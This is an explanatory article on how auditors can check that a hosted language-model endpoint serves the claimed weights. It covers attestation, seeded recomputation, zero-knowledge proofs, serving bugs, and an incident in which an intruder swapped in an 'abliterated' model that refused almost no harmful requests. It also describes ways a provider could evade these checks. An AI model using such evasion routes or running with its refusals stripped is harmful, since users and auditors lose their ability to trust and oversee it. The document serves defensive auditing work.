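Even a genuine mark certifies only the summary. A provider that generates answers and summaries separately can use the claimed model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and state that verifying the answer would require either a technical link between the answer and the summary or attestation of the system that serves them.

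## Tying an answer to particular weights

When a weight fingerprint and a behavioural test disagree, they may have examined different models. A provider can show an auditor files with the correct hashes while a different model answers customers. The hashes prove that the files exist, but not that they produced any particular answer. However many answers the auditor collects, behavioural tests can't establish which weights produced them, because different weights can behave the same way.

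The auditor needs evidence that links an answer to the weights that computed it. This evidence can come from the hardware, from repeating the computation, or from a mathematical proof by the provider, though such proofs still take a lot of computation.

### Attestation in a trusted execution environment

On an ordinary server, the operator can read the memory and replace any program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor designed to prevent this, even when the operator controls the rest of the machine. The processor can also sign a statement of what it loaded, called an attestation.

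Cai and colleagues describe how to serve a language model in this way. They combine two TEEs, because the inference program runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) but does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). The CPU's TEE, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, runs a whole virtual machine in protected memory. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, available on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, protects the GPU's memory and its connection to the CPU. The evidence builds up in steps:

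1. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU's TEE measures the core of the operating system, a small start-up file system and the start-up command. The result is a short code called the measurement.
2. A program in the start-up file system checks the disk, which holds the inference software, against an expected hash. The measurement already covers this program, so the provider can't remove the check without changing the measurement.
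3. The inference program hashes the model's weights and checks that they are the ones that belong to the model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of keys for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
5. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

The user checks the signature, then compares the measurement with the value expected for the published software. The user also has to check that the encrypted connection uses the program's public key. This last check ties the answer to the weights because only the program inside the TEE has the private key, so an answer that arrives over that connection must have passed through the measured program.

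Anyone can calculate the expected weight hash for an open-weight model, but for a closed model an outsider can only confirm that the hash stays the same. A safety evaluator can still record the hash of the closed model they tested and later check that the public endpoint loads weights with the same hash.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost of attestation by serving Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU:

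| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Total output per second | 1 | 117 tokens | 99 tokens | 15% lower |
| Total output per second | 64 | 971 tokens | 943 tokens | 3% lower |

A commercial provider handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the 3% figure is probably the most relevant. But the test used a small model on a single GPU. The largest models run across many GPUs that must constantly exchange data, and the overhead of protecting that traffic could be higher.

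### What attestation leaves out

With attestation, the user has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's word. NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is a problem for model verification because the machine is often in the provider's own building. The user also relies on someone having read the inference program. The attestation report identifies the code that started, but a faulty or dishonest program gets a valid signature too. Cai and colleagues therefore require the program to be open source, although the weights can stay private.

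Any part of the serving stack that the TEE doesn't measure can change without affecting the report. If the chat template is outside the measured disk, the provider can edit it. A web server in front of the TEE can add a system prompt to each request or change the temperature. Quantising the weights during loading or applying a separately loaded LoRA correction leaves the weight files and their hashes unchanged, so the measurement has to include the loading software and its settings.

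Attestation's most serious omission is how requests are routed. If the customer's encrypted connection ends at a router outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), the router can send one request to the attested machine and the next to a cheaper model, and show every customer the same genuine attestation report. The provider can rule this out by ending the connection inside the TEE, or by having the measured program sign each answer together with the prompt it received.

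### Recomputing an answer with the same random seed

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the computation instead of relying on special hardware. However, the outputs often don't match exactly, even with random sampling switched off. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model, run this way 1,000 times on the same input, produced 80 different outputs. The paper's main method, Token-DiFR, fixes the random seed so that sampling is repeatable, and allows for differences in rounding.

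A seed is a number from which software generates a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Many inference programs, including vLLM, use this sequence to choose each token. They draw a noise value $g_i$ for every token $i$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, multiply it by the temperature $T$, add it to the token's score $z_i$, and pick the token with the highest total:

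$$t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Across many seeds, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, but fixing the seed almost always leaves only one valid token.

In the earlier example, three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, at $T = 1$. An auditor who doesn't know the seed can't object whichever one the provider returns. Suppose the seed gives noise values of 0.3, 1.9 and −0.4. The totals are then 2.3, 2.9 and −0.4, so an honest provider must return the second token. A rounding difference of 0.01 would not change that. But if a quantised copy of the model computes scores of 2.4, 0.7 and 0.1, its totals are 2.7, 2.6 and −0.3, and it returns the first token.

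To check a real answer, the auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into the reference model in a single pass. This gives the scores at every position and is typically three to five times faster than generating the text. It also keeps one early disagreement from spoiling the rest of the comparison, because the reference model always continues from the provider's text. At each position the auditor adds the noise from the shared seed and calculates how far the provider's token $t^*$ falls short of the winner:

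$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The gap is 0 if the two agree. In the example, the quantised copy's token has a gap of 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6. The auditor caps very large gaps so that one strange token doesn't dominate the average. The auditor then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from deployments known to be honest.

The seed should come from the customer, or the provider should commit to it in advance. Otherwise, the provider could generate a short answer with another model and then search for a seed that reproduces it with the claimed weights.

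### How much text the auditor needs

*DiFR* tested the method on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. An honest provider's tokens matched the auditor's more than 98% of the time. Deployments with small faults often matched on over 95% of tokens, so a single token gives very little evidence. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The last column covers only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. In both AUROC columns, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

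| Fault | Tokens checked | AUROC | AUROC below 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 8-bit cache | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Wrong seed | 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some providers compress it to save memory. The paper's headline result, an AUROC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, comes from the third column. An auditor who may accuse a company of cheating should pay more attention to the last column and check nearer 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text. The method can also detect 8-bit quantisation within a few thousand tokens, whereas the rank-based test largely failed to detect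 it.

The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different types of GPU, and the rounding differences between them were large enough to hide it. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

A shared seed also makes cheating harder. One simple test measures how predictable an answer's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. *DiFR* defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average was right. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model, because changing the temperature doesn't make the model pick the tokens that the seed requires.

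### Comparing activations

When the two tokens agree, Token-DiFR provides no further information about the computation behind them. Activation-DiFR, a second method in the same paper, compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Each position has thousands of activations, too many to send with every answer, so the provider compresses them.

The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which might compress 4,096 activations into 8 numbers. The provider computes $f = Pa$ from its activations $a$ and sends $f$ with the answer. The auditor runs the reference model over the same text, computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own activations $\hat a$, and measures the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$. This random projection roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually stay far apart.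 Rounding produces a small distance and quantisation a larger one, even when both models choose the same token.

With two tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUROC above 0.999, or 0.985 when restricted to false-positive rates below 1%. With four tokens, both figures were 1.000. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. The method doesn't need a shared sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its software to record and send the compressed activations.

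However, matching activations show only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the claimed model over the finished text to collect the right activations. *DiFR* argues that this would cost as much as honest service, which seems too strong because the paper itself says that a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates it. The provider would still need enough memory for the full model but could save much of the computing time. Adding Token-DiFR would expose the substitution, because the small model's tokens would not fit the seed.

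### Honest differences and the provider's cooperation

The auditor has to decide which deployments count as honest before setting a threshold. *DiFR* ran the same 16-bit models on two types of GPU, on one GPU or four, and in two inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's. For the two smaller models, these changes made little difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face program produced an average gap of 0.06, slightly larger than the 0.05 for 4-bit quantisation. (Both averages leave out tokens that the reference model's sampling filters would have excluded, which were more common with the 4-bit model.) The paper excluded the Hugging Face runs from its main results for this model. An auditor who did the same could wrongly accuse a host that runs the right weights at full precision in different software. Including the runs would make smaller faults harder to detect.

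Token-DiFR also requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and disclose exactly how it turns the seed into noise. vLLM already supports this, and its code is public. A provider with its own sampling code would have to share it. The paper doesn't test Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller model propose tokens for the larger one to accept or reject. To support verification in that case, the provider would also have to record how it chose each token. Both methods need the weights, so a customer can use them only on open-weight models, though a developer can check its own closed model.

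At temperature zero the noise term disappears, so the auditor needs neither a seed nor the provider's permission. In November 2025, *DiFR* used this to check five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was between those of the 16-bit reference and a copy with an 8-bit cache, close to the precision it advertised. Silicon Flow's score was near that of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could still cheat by serving the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting.

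### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that it did the computation correctly, so the user needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) outlines the procedure. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a short code that fixes its weights, then proves that each response came from that model. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

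These proofs still add a large overhead to serving a model. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times ordinary serving per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

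*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Per weight and token, it is 40 to 64 times faster than the 2024 system zkLLM. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops. By Solberg's account, FlashProve checks only one token by default and doesn't check sampling. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models.

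Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too variable to prove exactly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely token as the 16-bit original 86.3% of the time, and scores 81.8% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A valid proof therefore shows that a particular quantised version of the published model gave the answer, and the provider has to serve that version to customers.

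*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only a sample of them, so an error outside the sample can go unnoticed. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

### What was in use by late 2026

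Most customers still get none of this evidence. In November 2026 Solberg wrote that a client of a hosted model "receives text and nothing else". Hardware for attestation is on sale, and *Verifiable AI Inference*, an informal survey from May (dcolley, 2026), lists NVIDIA's confidential computing and a product called Tinfoil Modelwrap. It also notes that providers' contracts typically don't tie the model on the bill to the weights that run. noze describes logs as the level of proof available in production, but logging of model requests is off by default in Amazon's Bedrock service. Because the operator keeps the log, it can help to reconstruct an honest mistake but is weak evidence that the operator didn't deliberately substitute another model.

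Cai and colleagues see adoption by providers as the main obstacle to attestation, more than its effect on speed. The recomputation and proof methods are available mainly as research software. *DiFR* comes with an open-source extension for vLLM, and the code for FlashProve and Sable is public. An outside auditor can already recompute an open-weight model's answers at temperature zero, but needs the provider's help to do anything comparable for a closed model.

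## When the weights match but the behaviour differs

An endpoint's answers can fail a comparison with the reference model even when the provider's weight files have the right hashes. Unless the provider served different files from the ones it showed the auditor, the cause is somewhere in the serving stack.

The auditor can look for the cause of the difference by changing one part of the stack at a time. Sampling settings come first because the auditor can set them in the request. To test the chat template, the loading options or the software, the auditor usually needs the provider's help or a local copy of the model. Batching and routing come last because their effects vary between requests and are hard to recognise until the auditor has ruled out causes that affect every request.

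### Sampling settings

A wrong temperature setting mainly changes how varied the answers are, but it can also lower a benchmark score. Cai and colleagues point out that if a provider does not disclose the temperature it uses, an auditor who sees a low score cannot tell whether the cause is a high temperature or a substituted model.

The right settings can differ between versions of one model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi K2 models, tests K2-0905 at a temperature of 0.6 and K2 Thinking at 1.0. An auditor who used 0.6 for both would create a difference that the provider did not cause.

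As a control, the auditor can repeat the comparison at temperature zero, where the sampling temperature and the filters that remove unlikely tokens no longer matter. If the difference disappears, sampling settings are the probable cause. Repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens already used, still apply at temperature zero, so the auditor has to switch them off separately. If the endpoint's answers to the same prompt still differ widely from one another, starting in the first few words, the provider is probably ignoring the requested temperature.

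Small temperature errors are easier to find with a simple statistic than with a sophisticated one. In *DiFR*, the average predictability of the tokens revealed a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 that Token-DiFR had missed.

### System prompt and chat template

A different system prompt or chat template still affects the answer at temperature zero, often from the first words. The tone, length or refusals may change, or the output may be malformed.

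Some hosts accept raw text, so the auditor can isolate this cause by formatting the prompt with the published template and bypassing the provider's. If the answers match the reference model's there but not through the chat interface, the template or a hidden system prompt is causing the difference. If the bill lists more input tokens than the published template would produce, the provider may be adding text.

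Tool calling is especially sensitive to these details. A model calls a tool, such as a search engine, by writing a request in a strict format that another program reads. After complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls on other companies' services, Moonshot began sending the same 4,000 requests to each host and comparing the responses with those from its own endpoint. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. One is the share of a host's tool calls that fit the required format. The other is an F1 score for whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot does:

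$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{requests where both call a tool}}{\text{host's tool calls} + \text{Moonshot's tool calls}}$$

These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Model | Host or software | Tool calls | F1 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-0905 | Moonshot AI | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| K2-0905 | vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
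| K2-0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,958 | reference | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | vLLM | 2,128 | at least 73% | 87.2% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |

Nebius and Chutes both had low F1 scores, but for opposite reasons. Working backwards from the formula shows that Nebius called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot did. Chutes called one on about 1,910 of the 1,958 requests where Moonshot did, but also on about 1,750 where Moonshot did not.

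Format errors are poor evidence of substituted weights. Almost a quarter of K2-0905 calls had the wrong format on vLLM, an open-source program that was presumably running Moonshot's released weights. Four commercial hosts did only slightly worse, at 72% to 73% correct. Moonshot AI recommends "guided encoding", which stops the model from producing tokens that would break the format. A host can add this without changing the weights.

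Moonshot also found a cause in the text the model receives. K2 makes more errors when the labels of earlier tool calls in a conversation depart from a particular pattern, because the input is then unfamiliar. Moonshot's own endpoint rewrites such labels before they reach the model, so a host that runs identical weights without this step gets more errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging K2 with Moonshot's test, advises users to download copies of the model with the updated chat templates.

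Moonshot's own endpoint also gives different results from run to run. In repeated runs its F1 averaged 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, so the company set its pass marks slightly lower, at 80% and 73%. The host NovitaAI scored 72.2% on K2 Thinking, which is too close to the pass mark to prove much. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, and it has published half of the test requests, which a host could learn to recognise.

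### Claude Code in spring 2026

Faults in a product built around a model can look like faults in the model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with its Claude models, complained about its quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in product settings and software. The weights did not cause the problems, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

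On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays that made the program appear frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

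In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but in a later, broader set of evaluations, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

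Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each. An outside auditor could start by sending the same task through Claude Code and directly to the API. If only the Claude Code answers are worse, the auditor can record the complete request the program sends, including its effort setting and conversation history, and restore one part at a time.

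### Precision chosen at loading

vLLM can quantise a model as it loads with a single start-up option, which leaves the model's files and their hashes unchanged. *DiFR* used this option to create its 8-bit models. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had to use pre-quantised weights, which a hash check would have detected.

Average benchmark scores reveal little about this kind of change. When Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit versions, no MMLU score changed by as much as half a point. Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics benchmark, but Llama-3-70B rose from 29.6% to 33.2% on a set of difficult science questions. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have made the larger model better at science, so at least some of these changes are probably noise.

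The effect is clearer in individual tokens. The results below come from *DiFR*'s seeded tests of Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives the share of tokens that the reference model's sampling filters would have excluded as too unlikely. For the remaining tokens, the last column gives the 99th percentile of the gap between each token and the reference model's choice.

| Deployment | Excluded tokens | Gap exceeded by 1 in 100 |
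|---|---|---|
| Correct settings, different GPU | 0.04% | 0.00 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.25% | 0.24 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.29% | 0.24 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.92% | 1.04 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.85% | 0.09 |

More than 90% of the 4-bit model's tokens had a gap of zero, so most of its text was what the original would have written from the same starting point. But it chose an excluded token about 20 times as often as an honest deployment did. In 500-token answers, the 4-bit model produces four or five excluded tokens per answer, while an honest deployment produces one in every five answers. The measurement doesn't show how much harm these tokens do, because an excluded token could be a harmless synonym or a wrong digit.

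The table also helps distinguish quantisation from a wrong temperature. Both faults produced about the same share of excluded tokens, but the other gaps were much smaller with the wrong temperature.

As a control, the auditor can load the reference model from the same files at 16, 8 and 4 bits, keep everything else fixed, and see which version the endpoint most resembles. The provider can disclose its start-up options, and attestation can confirm them if it covers the loading settings. Testing at the served precision also matters for safety, because someone can deliberately build a model that behaves differently once quantised.

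### Inference software and hardware

Changing the inference program or the processor usually causes small, scattered differences. Cai and colleagues ran the same models in different versions of vLLM and in Hugging Face's software, on two types of GPU. The log probabilities differed even within the first 20 tokens of an answer.

A bug can do much more damage, and its symptoms depend on what it breaks. To isolate it, the auditor can run the same weights and prompts on two systems that differ in only one component, such as the processor or the software version. Engineers with access to the code can test one step alone, for example by giving the sampling code a fixed list of scores and checking that it never drops the most likely token.

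Rare faults are hard to find by averaging. *DiFR* simulated a bug that made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reliably distinguish the faulty system from honest ones on different hardware. A score that used only the most extreme gaps separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

### Batching

Even with fixed weights, software and hardware, an endpoint can give different answers at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes an experiment that *DiFR* cites. The company's researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

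All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two continuations must have been so nearly tied that a tiny numerical difference could change which one was chosen. Later near-ties split the answers further.

The numerical difference comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

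The order in which the GPU adds numbers depends on how many other customers are using the server, because the server processes requests together in batches of varying size. With a small batch, the software may split one long sum between several cores to keep them busy, while with a large batch it may give each sum to a single core. Thinking Machines shows that a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply when a language model generates text. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

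The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order stayed the same at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since removing the suspected cause removed the effect. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions.

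*DiFR* notes that in a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in a batch can also influence which sub-networks process a given token, because each sub-network has limited capacity.

An auditor with a local copy can turn on the fixed operations and check whether repeated answers become identical. An auditor with access only to an endpoint can send the same prompts many times, at busy and quiet hours, and measure how much the answers vary. If the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's by no more than that, batching is enough to explain the difference. Batching alone should not make the endpoint consistently worse than the reference model.

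### Routing

When a provider sends some requests to a faulty or different server, the answers tend to fall into two groups rather than all changing in the same way. Some systems keep sending a user to the same server, so one user may see the problem constantly while another never sees it. The auditor should therefore repeat the same prompts across new sessions, accounts, regions and times of day, and record when each answer arrived. A cooperative provider can confirm whether routing is the cause by recording which server produced each answer and running the test prompts on each server directly.

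### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Several of these causes occurred together in August and September 2025, when users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic, which serves its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, found three separate bugs and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Bug | Main period | Models affected | Effect |
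|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | From 25–26 August to 4–12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from the choices |

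The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users much more often than the overall rate. On Amazon Bedrock the peak was only 0.18%, so an auditor who tested Sonnet 4 there would probably have found nothing wrong.

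The compiler bug came from a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the TPU, converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround for a related fault at temperature zero in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

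Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the search loses the first one, the software has to choose between the other two, with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. A token that should appear about a quarter of the time now appears almost three-quarters of the time. (*DiFR* attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to this bug, but McAllister attributes them to the misconfigured servers.)

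A hash check would not have detected the second or third bug, because neither involved the weight files. It would also have missed the routing error if the long-input servers loaded the same weights.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations also missed the problems. McAllister explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token need not lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were not running continuously on the systems that served customers. Even there, the routing error would have been hard to detect in its first weeks. If misrouting cut accuracy from 80% to 60% for 0.8% of requests, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take roughly 250,000 questions.

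The compiler bug was also confusing because it could affect a prompt on one run and not the next, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping the company identify and isolate the bugs. Anthropic then corrected the routing, reversed the faulty TPU changes and replaced the approximate search with an exact one. It also reversed the sampling change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not managed to reproduce the compiler bug there.

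Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, although a unit test would have needed the right batch size to trigger it. Unit tests would not have helped with the routing error, because each server might have passed its own tests.

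### Is it still the same model?

One reading of such cases is that the model has not changed. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had become worse, saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file (quoted in Willison, 2024). The software developer Simon Willison took a similar view of the Claude Code problems, writing on his link blog (2026) that "The models themselves were not to blame".

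This reading helps find and repair a fault. If the weights are intact, the provider can restore the old behaviour by reversing a setting, without retraining. It also helps prevent false accusations. A host that omits Moonshot's label-rewriting step has served Kimi K2 badly, but it has not sold customers a different model under that name.

Besides saying that the file was unchanged, Clinton said that every server ran exactly the same software and that the temperature had not changed. He needed those further claims because, as the 2025 bugs show, an unchanged file is not enough to rule out a real decline. The bugs don't show that the 2024 complaints were justified.

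The other reading is that the user relies on a system, and the system has changed. A programmer using Claude Code in late March 2026 could use Opus 4.6 only through that product's software and settings, unless they switched to the API. Safety test results are likewise evidence about the configuration tested. Results from a model run at 16 bits with one system prompt may not hold for an 8-bit deployment with another prompt, even though both load the same weights file.

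Like a strict equality test, this second reading requires a tolerance. Without one, every change in batch size would count as producing a different system. *DiFR* lets the user choose the tolerance, and Moonshot AI bases its pass marks on how much its own endpoint varies.

A provider can load the published weights and still run a service that behaves differently from the one evaluated. These two findings are compatible as long as the auditor states whether they tested the weights or the behaviour. For most customers and safety evaluators, the behaviour matters more because they depend on the answers. The weights matter more when someone accuses a provider of substituting a model, and a behavioural difference alone is not enough to support that accusation.

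## When behaviour looks the same but the weights differ

An endpoint can match the reference model on every test an auditor runs and still serve different weights. Reordering a model's hidden units changes its weights but not its behaviour, and a well-distilled student model behaves approximately like the reference. Someone can also alter one kind of behaviour and leave the rest matching the reference, as happened to a commercial endpoint in November 2026.

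### The Prime Intellect incident

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an "unauthorised party" replaced a deployment behind that model's endpoint at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. The replacement answered requests until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, just over 53 hours later.

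The new model was an "abliterated" copy of V4.1 Flash, modified to reduce or remove its refusals. The intruder didn't have to make this modification because an abliterated version was already publicly available. DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run them, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* explains. The intruder did not change the chat template, the serving configuration or the tokenizer.

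Prime Intellect tested the altered weights on two capability benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, and τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. It reports that both were "unaffected", without giving scores. It also ran three benchmarks of harmful requests:

| Benchmark | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
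| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The company doesn't explain how it decided what counted as a refusal, but differences this large would appear under any sensible scoring rule. They also fit the results of a pilot benchmark described in the CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, in which Tech Against Terrorism found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in abliterated open-weight models.

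Prime Intellect does not disclose how the replacement was detected. In *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports only how it became public. OpenRouter, which had been sending customers' requests to the endpoint, emailed the affected customers, and a developer posted the email online. According to the email, "an attacker with administrative access" swapped the model, and the return to the original began at 05:38 UTC on 10 November. The endpoint stopped serving requests on 13 November, and Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November.

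Faisal points out that the company has not disclosed how the intruder got in or how many requests the altered copy answered. The copy could have answered far fewer requests than the endpoint did in total, because the notice refers to "a deployment" behind the endpoint and there may have been others.

The company examined the disks and memory of the machines involved, along with the intruder's proxy (a program that relays traffic), and found no evidence that anyone had copied customers' data. It keeps no record of prompts or answers, so it presumably cannot count the harmful answers. Prime Intellect advised customers who relied on the model's refusals to review their own outputs from those days.

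### Three prompts can be enough

On JailbreakBench the original model failed to refuse 2 prompts in 100. Suppose an auditor sends three prompts of this kind, and the original answers each with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The probability that it answers all three is

$$0.02^3 = 0.000008$$

or 8 in a million. The altered copy answers 99% of such prompts, so it answers all three 97% of the time. Three prompts are therefore enough to distinguish two models that GPQA Diamond could not.

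The 2% is an estimate from 100 prompts, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 7%. At that rate, an honest endpoint would answer all three prompts about 3 times in 10,000, which is still rare. The choice of prompts matters more. The original failed to refuse 17.5% of the HarmBench prompts, so if all three prompts came from HarmBench, it would answer them all in about one in 190 audits. The auditor would need seven HarmBench prompts to get the probability below 8 in a million.

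The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the prompts are independent tests. A model tends to fail on the same few prompts each time, so three rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to three. The auditor can reduce this problem by first sending a larger set of prompts to the reference model several times and keeping prompts on different subjects that the model reliably refuses.

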